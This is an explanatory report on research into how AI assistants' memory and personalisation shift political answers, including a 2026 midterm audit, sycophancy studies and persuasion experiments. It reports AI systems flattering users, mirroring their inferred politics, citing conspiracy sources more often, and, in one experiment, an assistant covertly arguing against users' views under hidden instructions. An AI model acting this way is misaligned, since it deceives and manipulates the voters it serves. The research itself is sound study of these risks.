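For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) opened three new ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o. They wanted the first to remember four views common among Republicans: opposition to legal abortion, opposition to diversity programmes, support for gun rights and concern about vaccination. They wanted the second to remember the opposite views, and they switched memory off in the third.

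ChatGPT saved nothing when the researchers repeated the bare statements up to ten times, so they began to argue for each view and answer ChatGPT's follow-up questions. In the Democratic account, ChatGPT saved a note on abortion after eight messages, then saved support for diversity programmes and gun control after one message each. In the Republican account, it saved opposition to abortion after five messages and support for gun rights straight afterwards. But it responded with counterarguments to 20 messages against diversity programmes and 10 about vaccination, and saved neither view until the researchers told it to.

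If a memory system records one side's opinions more readily, it may also tailor answers more for that side. Two accounts are far too few to show that ChatGPT did this in general, and OpenAI has since rebuilt its memory system.

The researchers then asked eight questions in new chats, none of them about a candidate. When they asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT recommended better education in all three accounts, but for different reasons. It told the Republican that teaching national history and values would help "bridge the divisions". For the Democrat, it recommended more money for schools in underserved areas and, as a separate suggestion, expanding diversity programmes. Its list of the world's biggest problems put conflict first and environmental damage last for the Republican, but climate change first and conflict last for the Democrat. Its answers about the effects of climate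 change barely differed, and its choice of news stories showed no partisan pattern.

The differences were clearer when the researchers entered the same four views as a standing instruction. ChatGPT then advised the Republican to finish border barriers and enforce immigration law, although none of the four views concerned immigration. It had apparently inferred from a few opinions that the user supported the party's whole platform. That would poorly serve a voter who opposes abortion but wants more immigration.

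To measure how alike two answers were, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu used Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

On average, the neutral answers had a similarity score of 0.31 with the Democratic memory answers and 0.25 with the Republican ones. The closest match, 0.32, was between the neutral answers and those based on the Democratic standing instruction, which the researchers took as support for earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left by default. But the scores are a poor guide to politics, because the two sets of answers for the Republican, one based on memory and one on the instruction, scored only 0.23 with each other, while the Republican and Democratic memory answers scored 0.24.

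Chance is a bigger problem, because the researchers put most questions to each account only once, and ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. When they asked the same account the question about news again on another day, most of the stories changed. Their study therefore gives good examples of how a remembered view might affect an unrelated answer, but it can't separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation.

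### Two weeks of real chats

Few people argue about abortion with ChatGPT long enough for it to save a note on their views. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 students at US colleges to send their everyday questions to a study chatbot for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, and a typical conversation came to about 34,000 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words. Seventeen of the students were liberal, ten moderate and eleven conservative.

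The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini write explanations of political topics, with and without a student's conversation in the context. Each student rated on a four-point scale how closely the explanations reflected their own views. The models also inferred each student's politics from the conversation, and the student judged the accuracy of the inference. GPT 4.1 Mini was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students and Claude for 45%.

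The explanations reflected students' views more only when the model could infer those views accurately, and the ratings were then about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher than when it couldn't. This is a sizeable difference on a four-point scale, and it came from conversations that the students had not held to reveal their politics. The result suggests that a model needs a fairly clear idea of someone's politics before it can mirror them.

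A wrong guess could still do harm. If a model mistook a conservative student for a liberal, it might give a more liberal explanation, which the student would rate as a poor reflection of their views. These ratings measured how well an answer reflected the student's views, so they would miss some slant of this kind.

In a second test, Jain and colleagues measured flattery by asking five models for personal advice and having another model judge whether the replies were too quick to take the user's side. This test also included a memory profile, a short summary of what the conversation revealed about the student, which is closer to what a commercial assistant stores. With the profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro became 45% more sycophantic, Claude Sonnet 4 33% and GPT 4.1 Mini 16%. For these three models, the profile had a larger effect than the full conversation.

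GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant rise with either. This suggests that memory needn't make a model more sycophantic, but the researchers didn't include GPT 5.1 in the political test. A model might still describe a tax plan in the terms a user prefers, even if it doesn't flatter that user about a quarrel with a flatmate.

Some of the rise in sycophancy did not depend on information about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more sycophantic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%, after the researchers gave them invented conversations that didn't come from the student. A long context can apparently make a model more agreeable regardless of what the context contains.

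Users may not notice any of this. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a paper by Chang and Chen, in the 2026 *Findings* volume of the language-technology conference EMNLP, as finding that personalisation can affect a chatbot's reply even when the reply doesn't refer to it directly. So the Texan can't assume that an answer that doesn't mention day care wasn't influenced by the notes on day care.

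### The Princeton audit of the 2026 midterms

The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton has gone furthest in testing memory as voters encounter it. Its researchers ran a field audit, a test conducted in real users' own accounts instead of through a developer interface or invented profiles. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races: Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine.

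Each participant first answered a survey about their party, ideology, feelings toward both parties and planned Senate vote. The researchers did not share these answers with ChatGPT, so its only information about a participant came from their earlier chats. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent a set of questions through their accounts and recorded the replies. An earlier study, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), also used participants' own accounts, but they had to copy each prompt into a new chat by hand.

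Political scientists on the team chose the questions, which fell into four groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| What the candidates stand for | The views of Ohio's Senate candidates on corruption by companies |
| The Trump administration | What the tariffs have done to the country |
| Advice on how to vote | Which Texas Senate candidate to choose if the cost of living matters most |
| Local news about the election | What took place at a Trump rally in Port Huron |

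The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Participants read all the replies before sharing them and could hide any part. Software then removed remaining sensitive details.

Two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, judged the partisan slant of each reply on a scale from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each model saw all four replies to a question together, in random order, and wasn't told which ones had drawn on memory.

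Two replies with different memory settings differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than chance variation would explain. A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread, and 0.12 of one is roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. If memory made no difference, a result this large would turn up less than once in a thousand such studies. Replies also moved toward the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The evidence for this shift is weaker, but it passes the usual one-in-twenty threshold for statistical significance.

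The judges found that ChatGPT gave an outright endorsement in only 2 of its 576 replies to questions asking for voting advice. Both endorsements occurred with memory on, but this is weak evidence that memory made them more likely. If memory had no effect, both would still have occurred with memory on about a quarter of the time.

Memory changed slant most on questions about news. People who ask what happened at a rally want a report rather than advice, and have little reason to expect an answer tailored to them. The effect may be larger for news because ChatGPT has more choice about what to include. In an account of a rally, it can focus on the speech, the crowd, the protesters or the false claims, while a question about where two candidates stand on corruption largely determines the structure of the reply. OpenAI may also have trained ChatGPT to be more careful when someone asks who to vote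 for.

Other differences were small. With memory on, ChatGPT's replies were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's post, as quoted by Nieman Lab. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so they attribute the slant to what the replies emphasised.

### Separating memory from chance

ChatGPT's replies vary even when nothing about the user changes, so a simple comparison of one reply with memory and one without would exaggerate the effect. The second reply in each setting allows the researchers to subtract this ordinary variation. If P₁ and P₂ are the ratings with memory on, and T₁ and T₂ the ratings with memory off, the effect for one question is:

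effect = average of |Pᵢ − Tⱼ| − average of |P₁ − P₂| and |T₁ − T₂|

In an invented example, the judges rate the Texan's two replies with memory on at −1 and −2, and the two with memory off at 0 and −0.5.

| Pair | Ratings | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| On and off | −1 and 0 | 1 |
| On and off | −1 and −0.5 | 0.5 |
| On and off | −2 and 0 | 2 |
| On and off | −2 and −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both on | −1 and −2 | 1 |
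| Both off | 0 and −0.5 | 0.5 |

The four gaps across settings average 1.25 points. The two gaps within settings average 0.75, so the effect of memory is 0.5 points.

This follows the diagram in the Algorithms+Elections Project's post, which subtracts the gap between replies in the same setting. The post's summary instead defines the effect as the gap across settings minus only the gap between two replies without memory, which here would be 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75 points. The summary's result of 0.12 standard deviations uses this second definition.

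The choice of definition matters if memory makes replies less consistent. Suppose ChatGPT always scores 0 with memory off, and scores either +1 or −1 at random with memory on. Memory then favours neither party on average. The summary's definition would count the added inconsistency as a 1-point effect of memory, and the diagram's would count it as an average effect of 0.5 points.

Neither definition shows which party benefits, because absolute gaps have no direction. That takes a signed comparison, which in its simplest form is:

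shift toward own side = s × (average with memory on − average with memory off)

Here, s is +1 for a Republican and −1 for a Democrat. In the invented example, the averages are −1.5 and −0.25, so the replies moved 1.25 points toward the Democrats. That is toward the Texan's own side if the Texan is a Democrat, and away from it if the Texan is a Republican.

This second measure captures mirroring, but averaging it over everyone can hide a net tilt toward one party. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the average would be 0.10 if each group's answers moved 0.10 toward its own side. It would also be 0.10 if Democrats' answers moved 0.20 toward their side and Republicans' didn't move, in which case memory would help Democrats overall.

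The mean also doesn't show how the shift is distributed across answers. On the judges' scale, 0.10 standard deviations is a little under 0.1 points, and no reader could detect a change of that size in a single answer. But the mean would be about the same if one answer in twelve moved by a whole point and the others didn't change. That shift would be large enough to matter to a voter who got that answer.

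### Two voters' answers

The Algorithms+Elections Project published two examples with shifts much larger than average. A Republican in Ohio asked who to vote for in the Senate race and named prescription drug costs as the main concern. The judges rated ChatGPT's answer −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. A Democrat in Michigan asked the same kind of question and named protecting democracy. The judges rated that answer 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, when ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate.

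Both answers mirrored the user by moving toward the user's own party, but memory removed a Democratic slant from the Republican's answer and added one to the Democrat's. If ChatGPT's default answers generally lean toward the Democrats, as models' answers to survey questions did in Törnberg and Schimmel's tests, memory could make many Republicans' answers more balanced and many Democrats' less so. Someone who opposes all partisan drift would object to both changes, while someone who cares about neutrality would object only to the slant added in Michigan.

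A rating of 0 means the judges thought the text favoured neither side, which doesn't guarantee a good answer. If one candidate in Ohio had a detailed plan for drug prices and the other had none, an accurate answer might well deserve −1.5, and ChatGPT could reach 0 only by leaving out some of that difference.

The Michigan example may have more to do with how ChatGPT interpreted the question. "Protecting democracy" means different things to different voters. ChatGPT may have covered several readings without memory, but used memory to guess which one this user had in mind and found that the Democrat fitted it better. That would be a reasonable way to interpret an unclear phrase, but it would still rely on an inferred ideology that the user never offered as a basis for advice.

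These are single cases, and a few questions will show large gaps by chance alone. In the worked example above, two replies with identical settings differed by a full point.

### Which sources an answer cites

If memory changed the sources ChatGPT uses, that might explain a change in slant. In April 2026, Columbia Journalism Review reported that no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the presentation of news and news sources. The Princeton audit has since found no substantial difference in sources, but a controlled experiment the same autumn found one.

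Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested three OpenAI models and three Anthropic models on five questions about the midterms. The models ran in an open-source harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, instructions and notes. For each question, the search tool returned the same ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from the centre, three from right-leaning publishers and one that advanced a false claim or conspiracy theory. Only the memory varied, a single sentence such as "The user identifies as a Republican" that the model received just before the question. Each combination of model, memory and question ran ten times, for 3,000 trials.

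To score the partisan balance of an answer, Hagar took the first three articles it cited:

balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) ÷ articles counted

An answer that first cites two left-leaning publishers and one from the centre would score −0.67. Without memory, all six models leaned somewhat left, averaging between −0.10 and −0.36.

| Remembered fact | Change, averaged over the six models |
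|---|---|
| Likes to read a named publisher | The publisher appeared among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
| Is a Republican | Balance moved 0.125 to the right |
| Is a Democrat | Balance moved 0.035 to the left (not significant) |
| Is a college professor | Balance moved 0.04 to the left (not significant) |
| Is a real estate broker | Balance moved 0.03 to the left (not significant) |
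| Distrusts the mainstream media and has a theory about election integrity | Balance moved 0.123 to the right, and the article with false claims appeared in 6 more answers per 100 |
| Keeps a houseplant on the desk | No detectable change |

The shift for a Republican is equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. The Democratic shift may have been smaller because the models already cited more left-leaning sources. If users were split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, the two shifts would move the average 0.045 to the right, closer to zero.

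The occupation memories are the best guide to the Texan's situation. Professors are among the most Democratic occupations in the United States and real estate brokers among the most Republican, but neither memory had a significant effect, and the broker memory's effect, if any, was in the opposite direction from the one expected. A model can surely infer that professors tend to vote for Democrats, but in this test it either didn't make that inference or didn't use it when choosing sources. A single job title provides much less information than months of notes, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from many such clues together.

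Differences in how explicitly memories state a user's politics may explain why the Princeton researchers saw no substantial change in sources. Hagar's Republican memory named the party, while Dash and colleagues found very few political opinions in ChatGPT's real notes. If most of the Princeton participants' notes were more like Hagar's job titles than Hagar's party labels, we would expect little change in sources. But Hagar also fixed the search results, while ChatGPT searches the live web and can use memory to word the search, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

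The memory that the user distrusts the media had the most worrying effect, although the models varied greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the articles with false or conspiratorial claims in 24% of its answers without memory and 54% with it. None of the three OpenAI models cited them. A model may cite such an article to rebut it, and a rebuttal could be more useful than silence to a user who has probably heard the claim already. But the citation also gives a sceptical reader a direct link to the claim.

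### When the slant comes from emphasis

An answer can favour one side without making a false statement or using a biased source. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4o write liberal and conservative accounts of the same historical events. All the accounts were factually accurate and differed only in framing, tone and emphasis.

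The Princeton researchers found little difference in tone, which leaves emphasis as the likely cause of the slant. This makes it hard to keep tailoring of topic apart from tailoring of slant, since both work by giving some things more room than others. One way to distinguish them is to treat an answer's slant as the average slant of its parts, with each part weighted by its share of the text:

slant of the answer = Σ (share of the text on a topic × slant of the text on that topic)

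Suppose an answer to the Texan covers only child care and taxes. The text on child care scores −1 because the Democrat has a fuller plan, and the text on taxes scores +1 because the Republican does.

| | Child care: share and slant | Taxes: share and slant | Slant of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 50%, −1 | 50%, +1 | 0 |
| Memory on, only the shares change | 80%, −1 | 20%, +1 | −0.6 |
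| Memory on, the treatment changes too | 80%, −1.5 | 20%, +0.5 | −1.1 |

In the second row, the assistant describes each plan exactly as it did before but writes more about child care, because the Texan has two children in day care. This tailoring of topic moves the answer 0.6 points toward the Democrat. In the third row, the assistant also describes both subjects more favorably to the Democrat, and this tailoring of slant moves the answer another 0.5 points.

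The Princeton judges rated whole answers, so their scores don't show whether memory changed how much space each subject got or how the answer treated it. An answer that gave both subjects equal space but scored −1.6 on one and +0.4 on the other would also score −0.6 overall. The shift of 0.10 standard deviations toward users' own parties could therefore come entirely from ChatGPT responding to what people had told it about their lives, with no favouritism on any issue, or equally from a guess about their politics.

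Scoring each topic separately would help, but the result depends on how researchers define the topics. If a candidate proposes a tax credit for parents, one researcher might count it under child care and another under taxes. The narrower the topics, the more of the slant will look like a choice of topic. If every sentence were its own topic, even omitting the best argument for one candidate would count as a choice of topic.

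It is easier to test why an assistant made a choice than to classify the choice. Suppose two renters each have two children in day care, and the assistant's notes on them differ only in suggesting that the first is a Republican and the second a Democrat. If the assistant gives both the same answer, it is responding to their circumstances. If it gives the second renter more about the Democrat's plan, it is responding to their politics. The difference would matter to supporters of tailoring, most of whom want an assistant to respond to the day care and not to the party. But it makes no difference to the candidates, because either way the Republican gets less space in answers to people with young children.

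### Why the effect is smaller than in experiments with prompts

In the POLI-SHIFT experiments, the answers that models gave to liberal and conservative users differed by at least 0.61 points on a scale four points long, or about 15% of the scale. The Princeton audit compared each user with and without memory, so the equivalent gap between a Democrat and a Republican is twice the average shift, or about 0.2 standard deviations, which is less than 3% of the judges' scale. The two scales measure different things, but a rough comparison suggests that the effect was several times smaller in real accounts.

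The simplest explanation is that real notes contain weaker clues to a user's politics. POLI-SHIFT stated each user's ideology, and the simulated users in Bisbee and colleagues' study argued for their side throughout. A participant in the Princeton audit may have used ChatGPT only for recipes and spreadsheets. Jain and colleagues found that even with two weeks of conversation in the context, models inferred many students' politics wrongly or not at all. The average effect of 0.10 across 160 people includes those whose notes reveal nothing about their politics, so the effect is probably larger for the others.

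The questions also gave the model fewer chances to agree with the user. Three of the four groups of questions asked for information rather than the model's own view, and the model almost never made a recommendation even when asked for advice.

Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often access a user's name, rough location and usage data. If it uses these, it tailors its answers somewhat in both settings, and the comparison cancels out that tailoring. The voting questions also include a state and a priority, so a user who says that protecting democracy matters most hints at their politics whether memory is on or off. The audit therefore measures what memory adds to this other information. That is the right measure for judging memory, but it understates how much ChatGPT's answers depend on who is asking.

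Random errors by the judges could also shrink the result, because they spread the ratings more widely and the same shift then amounts to a smaller fraction of a standard deviation.

### How far to trust the numbers

The Algorithms+Elections Project calls its analysis preliminary and says the numbers may change. It republished the post on 18 November with the same figures, still labelled preliminary, and is preparing a fuller report with more experiments and audits. The finding that memory changes slant seems fairly secure, but the evidence that the change favours the user's own party could more easily weaken or disappear, since it is based on 160 people and only narrowly passed a lenient threshold.

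The participants may not be typical either. They agreed to install an extension that sent questions from their accounts and to share the replies, and people with very private chat histories would probably have refused. Participants could also hide parts of an answer before the judges saw it. If they hid the most personal passages, the judges may have missed some of the clearest tailoring.

The two models used as judges didn't know the participant's party. If a judge consistently rates answers too far to the left, the error affects answers with and without memory equally, so it cancels out when they are compared. But it still affects whether a particular answer is rated as balanced. The claim that the Ohio Republican's answer moved toward balance therefore depends on whether the judges' zero point is accurate.

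The judging was also not fully blind, because an answer that begins by mentioning the user's night shifts has obviously drawn on memory. Judges also saw four answers side by side, which makes small differences easier to spot, whereas a voter normally reads one. People might not notice a difference of 0.1 points, or might disagree with the judges about which side an answer favours.

Finally, the audit covered one product over four days. OpenAI often changes its models and memory system, and competing assistants use different notes and rules. Meta AI, which can also draw on Facebook and Instagram accounts, might mirror its users far more than ChatGPT did.

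## Whether tailored answers change what voters think

A slanted answer affects an election only if it changes what someone believes or does. One possible harm is persuasion, which moves people toward a goal someone has set, whatever they thought before. ChatGPT would be doing this if it tried to win every Texan over to the Republican candidate. Another possible harm is reinforcement, which makes people surer of what they already believe. An example would be giving Democrats extra reasons to vote for the Democrat and Republicans extra reasons to vote for the Republican.

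Memory seems more likely to reinforce users' political views than to change them, because ChatGPT's answers in the Princeton audit moved slightly toward users' own parties without anyone telling it to favour a candidate. However, most experiments have tested persuasion, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effects of memory.

### The arithmetic of mirroring

Suppose mirrored answers shift users' opinions toward the views in those answers. Take equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and a scale from 0 (firmly for the Democrat) to 100 (firmly for the Republican). Democrats start at an average of 20 and Republicans at 80.

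| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 20 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Equal mirroring | 18 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Stronger mirroring for Republicans | 19 | 83 | 64 | 51 |
| The same lean for everyone | 22 | 82 | 60 | 52 |

If an assistant mirrors both sides equally, the gap between them widens but the average stays at 50. If it mirrors one side more than the other, both the gap and the average change. If it gives everyone answers with the same lean, only the average changes.

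If Democrats move d points toward their own side, Republicans move r points toward theirs, and Republicans make up a share p of users, then:

widening of the gap = d + r

net tilt toward the Republican = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Equal mirroring is therefore neutral only when an assistant has equal numbers of users from both parties. If 60% of users are Democrats and 40% are Republicans, and each group moves two points toward its own party's candidate, the net shift is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 points toward the Democrat.

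### What personal data add to persuasion

Chatbots are very persuasive when someone instructs them to be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in experiments with 6,923 people. Much of the advantage came from producing a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, experts who had trained against it could match its persuasiveness. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

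An assistant with memory has information about the user, which might make it even more persuasive. The largest test of this idea is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

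Some of the chatbots received personal data. In the simplest version, this was the participant's first rating and a written explanation of it. Other versions added nine details, including age, ideology and party. On average, personal data made the chatbots 0.43 points more persuasive, and the gain never exceeded one point in any version. Other changes did much more:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
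|---|---|
| Giving the chatbot personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the chatbot to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting the replies most likely to persuade (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Replacing one version of GPT-4o with a newer one | 3.50 |

The chatbots were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and the most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was instructed to rely on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

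*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to find a much larger benefit from personal data. In the study, 900 people argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, in a short debate against another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher against GPT-4 with personal data than against a human without it.

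That figure combines the effect of personal data with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. Without personal data, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4's odds were 49% higher with personal data than without it. The original article called this increase statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that claim to a calculation error. The corrected range runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase.

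The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, too few to distinguish a large benefit from none. The formats may also explain part of the difference. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had little chance to present evidence or learn about its opponent. The British conversations averaged seven turns, in which participants could reveal much of what a profile would have contained.

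What researchers measure also matters. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that people rated political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate more to the politicians who used them. But people may find a message persuasive because they already agree with it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) examined persuasion on controversial issues and found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

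Personal data thus seem to do little to make a persuader more effective. That should reassure people who worry about microtargeting more than people who worry about mirroring. The chatbot in the British experiments used personal data to argue for a position the researchers had chosen in advance, whereas an assistant that mirrors its users changes the position it presents to suit them.

### Chatbots that campaign for a candidate

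*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot that supported one of two leading candidates. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters just over two points toward Trump. The shifts in Canada and Poland averaged ten points.

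The chatbots also affected how people said they would vote if the election were that day:

| Candidate the chatbot supported | Increase in the share choosing that candidate, compared with people whose chatbot supported the opponent |
|---|---|
| Harris (United States) | 3.1 points |
| Trump (United States) | 2.2 points |
| Carney (Canada) | 8.4 points |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 points |
| Trzaskowski (Poland) | 9.5 points |
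| Nawrocki (Poland) | 6.3 points |

These results measure stated intentions, and each comparison includes the effect of the opposing chatbot. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real campaigns. In Poland, a version of the chatbot without personalisation changed vote choice about as much as the standard one, which is consistent with the British result.

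Some participants talked to a chatbot that supported the candidate they already preferred, which is closer to what mirroring would do. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that these conversations strengthened people's views, though the chatbots had more effect on people who opposed the candidate being promoted. In the United States, the conversations also raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale and Harris supporters' by 2.4. At least half of each group had already put their likelihood at 100, so the effect was larger among the rest.

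Mirrored answers might therefore influence an election by getting people to vote, even if they change nobody's preferred candidate. Because these gains are so similar, most of the extra votes would cancel out. The evidence from the other countries is mixed. Canadian supporters showed no significant overall increase. In Poland, Trzaskowski's supporters became 4.4 points more likely to vote, an effect that almost disappeared without personalisation, while Nawrocki's supporters showed no significant change. With so many subgroups, the Polish result may be due to chance, but it is a reason to measure turnout as well as opinion.

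### Eight weeks of covert argument

Researchers arranged all of these conversations, and most people don't ask their assistant to argue with them about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who first spent four weeks getting used to it. They asked voters who already had another assistant to bring a file of their preferences and instructions, so the new one started with some information about them.

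For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the topic could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary assistant. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The covert effect could be zero, since its uncertainty range is −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, and the effect of the open conversation was 0.36.

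The covert assistant rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics about the economy. When it mentioned basic income, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users who gave it more opportunities received more than twice as many covert arguments as those who gave it few, but they were no more persuaded.

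Timing explains some of the difference, because participants answered the questions right after the open conversation, while many had seen their last covert argument days or weeks before. But in the first British experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would still be about four times that of the covert arguments.

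The lack of openings matters less for election questions, since the user raises the subject. A Texan who asks which Senate candidate to choose will read something about the candidates. But such questions are rare. In late September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. The people who ask may also be the most politically engaged, whose views are hardest to change.

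When the assistant argued covertly, users rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose assistant mirrored its users' views might avoid this reaction, because people seem less likely to notice a bias they share.

These results support Tadepalli's (2026) view in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies haven't appeared in real life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects influence to be harder to achieve in the real world. However, a shift of about a point would be very hard to see in election results, so not seeing one is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

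### Whether agreement makes people more certain

People can reinforce their own views through the questions they ask. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans research universal health care, student debt or funding for sanctuary cities, using either web search or a chatbot. Both drew on the same balanced set of articles. On average, the share of a person's queries that favoured their existing view exceeded the share that opposed it by 1.5 percentage points with web search and by 15 to 16 with a chatbot, perhaps because people express more of their opinions in conversation.

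In a second experiment, people used a chatbot that favoured their side, opposed it or was neutral. The difference was 43 points with the agreeing chatbot, 16 with the neutral one and 12 with the opposing one. An agreeing assistant could therefore start a loop in which a slanted answer leads to a one-sided question, whose wording slants the next answer further. This loop doesn't require memory, but memory could carry it into later conversations.

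The effect on opinions was less clear. People who used the agreeing chatbot moved 0.27 points further toward their own side on a six-point scale, while those who used the neutral chatbot didn't move on average. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Users of the agreeing chatbot also showed a stronger preference for an article on their own side over one on the other side. People noticed the bias of the opposing chatbot, but they didn't rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

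Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how an agreeable source could mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose a voter gives even odds that a candidate's plan would make child care cheaper. If the plan works, 80% of expert reports will be favourable, and if it doesn't, only 40% will be. After reading f favourable and u unfavourable reports, the voter should update like this:

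new odds = old odds × (0.8 ÷ 0.4)^f × (0.2 ÷ 0.6)^u

In this invented example, the plan doesn't work. A representative set of ten reports contains four favourable and six unfavourable ones, and reading it lowers the voter's confidence that the plan works from 50% to about 2%. If the voter has mentioned liking the plan, and the assistant instead picks eight favourable reports and two unfavourable ones, the mix expected if the plan worked, the voter's confidence rises to about 97%. Every report is genuine, and the voter's reasoning is sound except for the assumption that the assistant chose the reports without regard to what the voter thinks.

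A voter who knew how the assistant had picked the reports would give them less weight, which is an argument for telling users when memory has shaped an answer. Batista and Griffiths also show that across many such people, evidence that matches their existing beliefs makes individuals more certain, some of the truth and others of a mistake, but does not change the average belief.

The researchers tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each round they told a chatbot their guess and how confident they were, and the chatbot then gave them another sequence. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might get 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule.

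With the default GPT-5.1, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points out of 100. When the chatbot gave random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. The default chatbot's results were close to those of a chatbot that the researchers had told to confirm every guess.

A Senate race is very different from a number puzzle because voters have firmer opinions about it and many other sources of information. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme and more certain. However, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports personalised conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy in which the AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's views. Attempts to weaken views reduced people's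 confidence for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect.

That is the most direct evidence against the fear of reinforcement, though it may not contradict the other findings. People who are already confident can't become much more confident. Lin and colleagues measured support for a candidate and likelihood of voting, which could rise even if confidence in a policy view didn't. People may also be more guarded with an AI that openly tries to strengthen their opinion than with one that quietly gives them a selective summary.

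### What happened with social media feeds

Researchers have studied reinforcement on social media for longer. In an experiment around the 2020 US election, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues worked with Meta to cut content from like-minded sources in consenting users' Facebook feeds by about a third for three months. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports no measurable effect on how extreme users' views were or how they felt about the other party. In a companion experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced Facebook and Instagram users' personalised feeds with chronological ones. This changed what people saw but had no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge.

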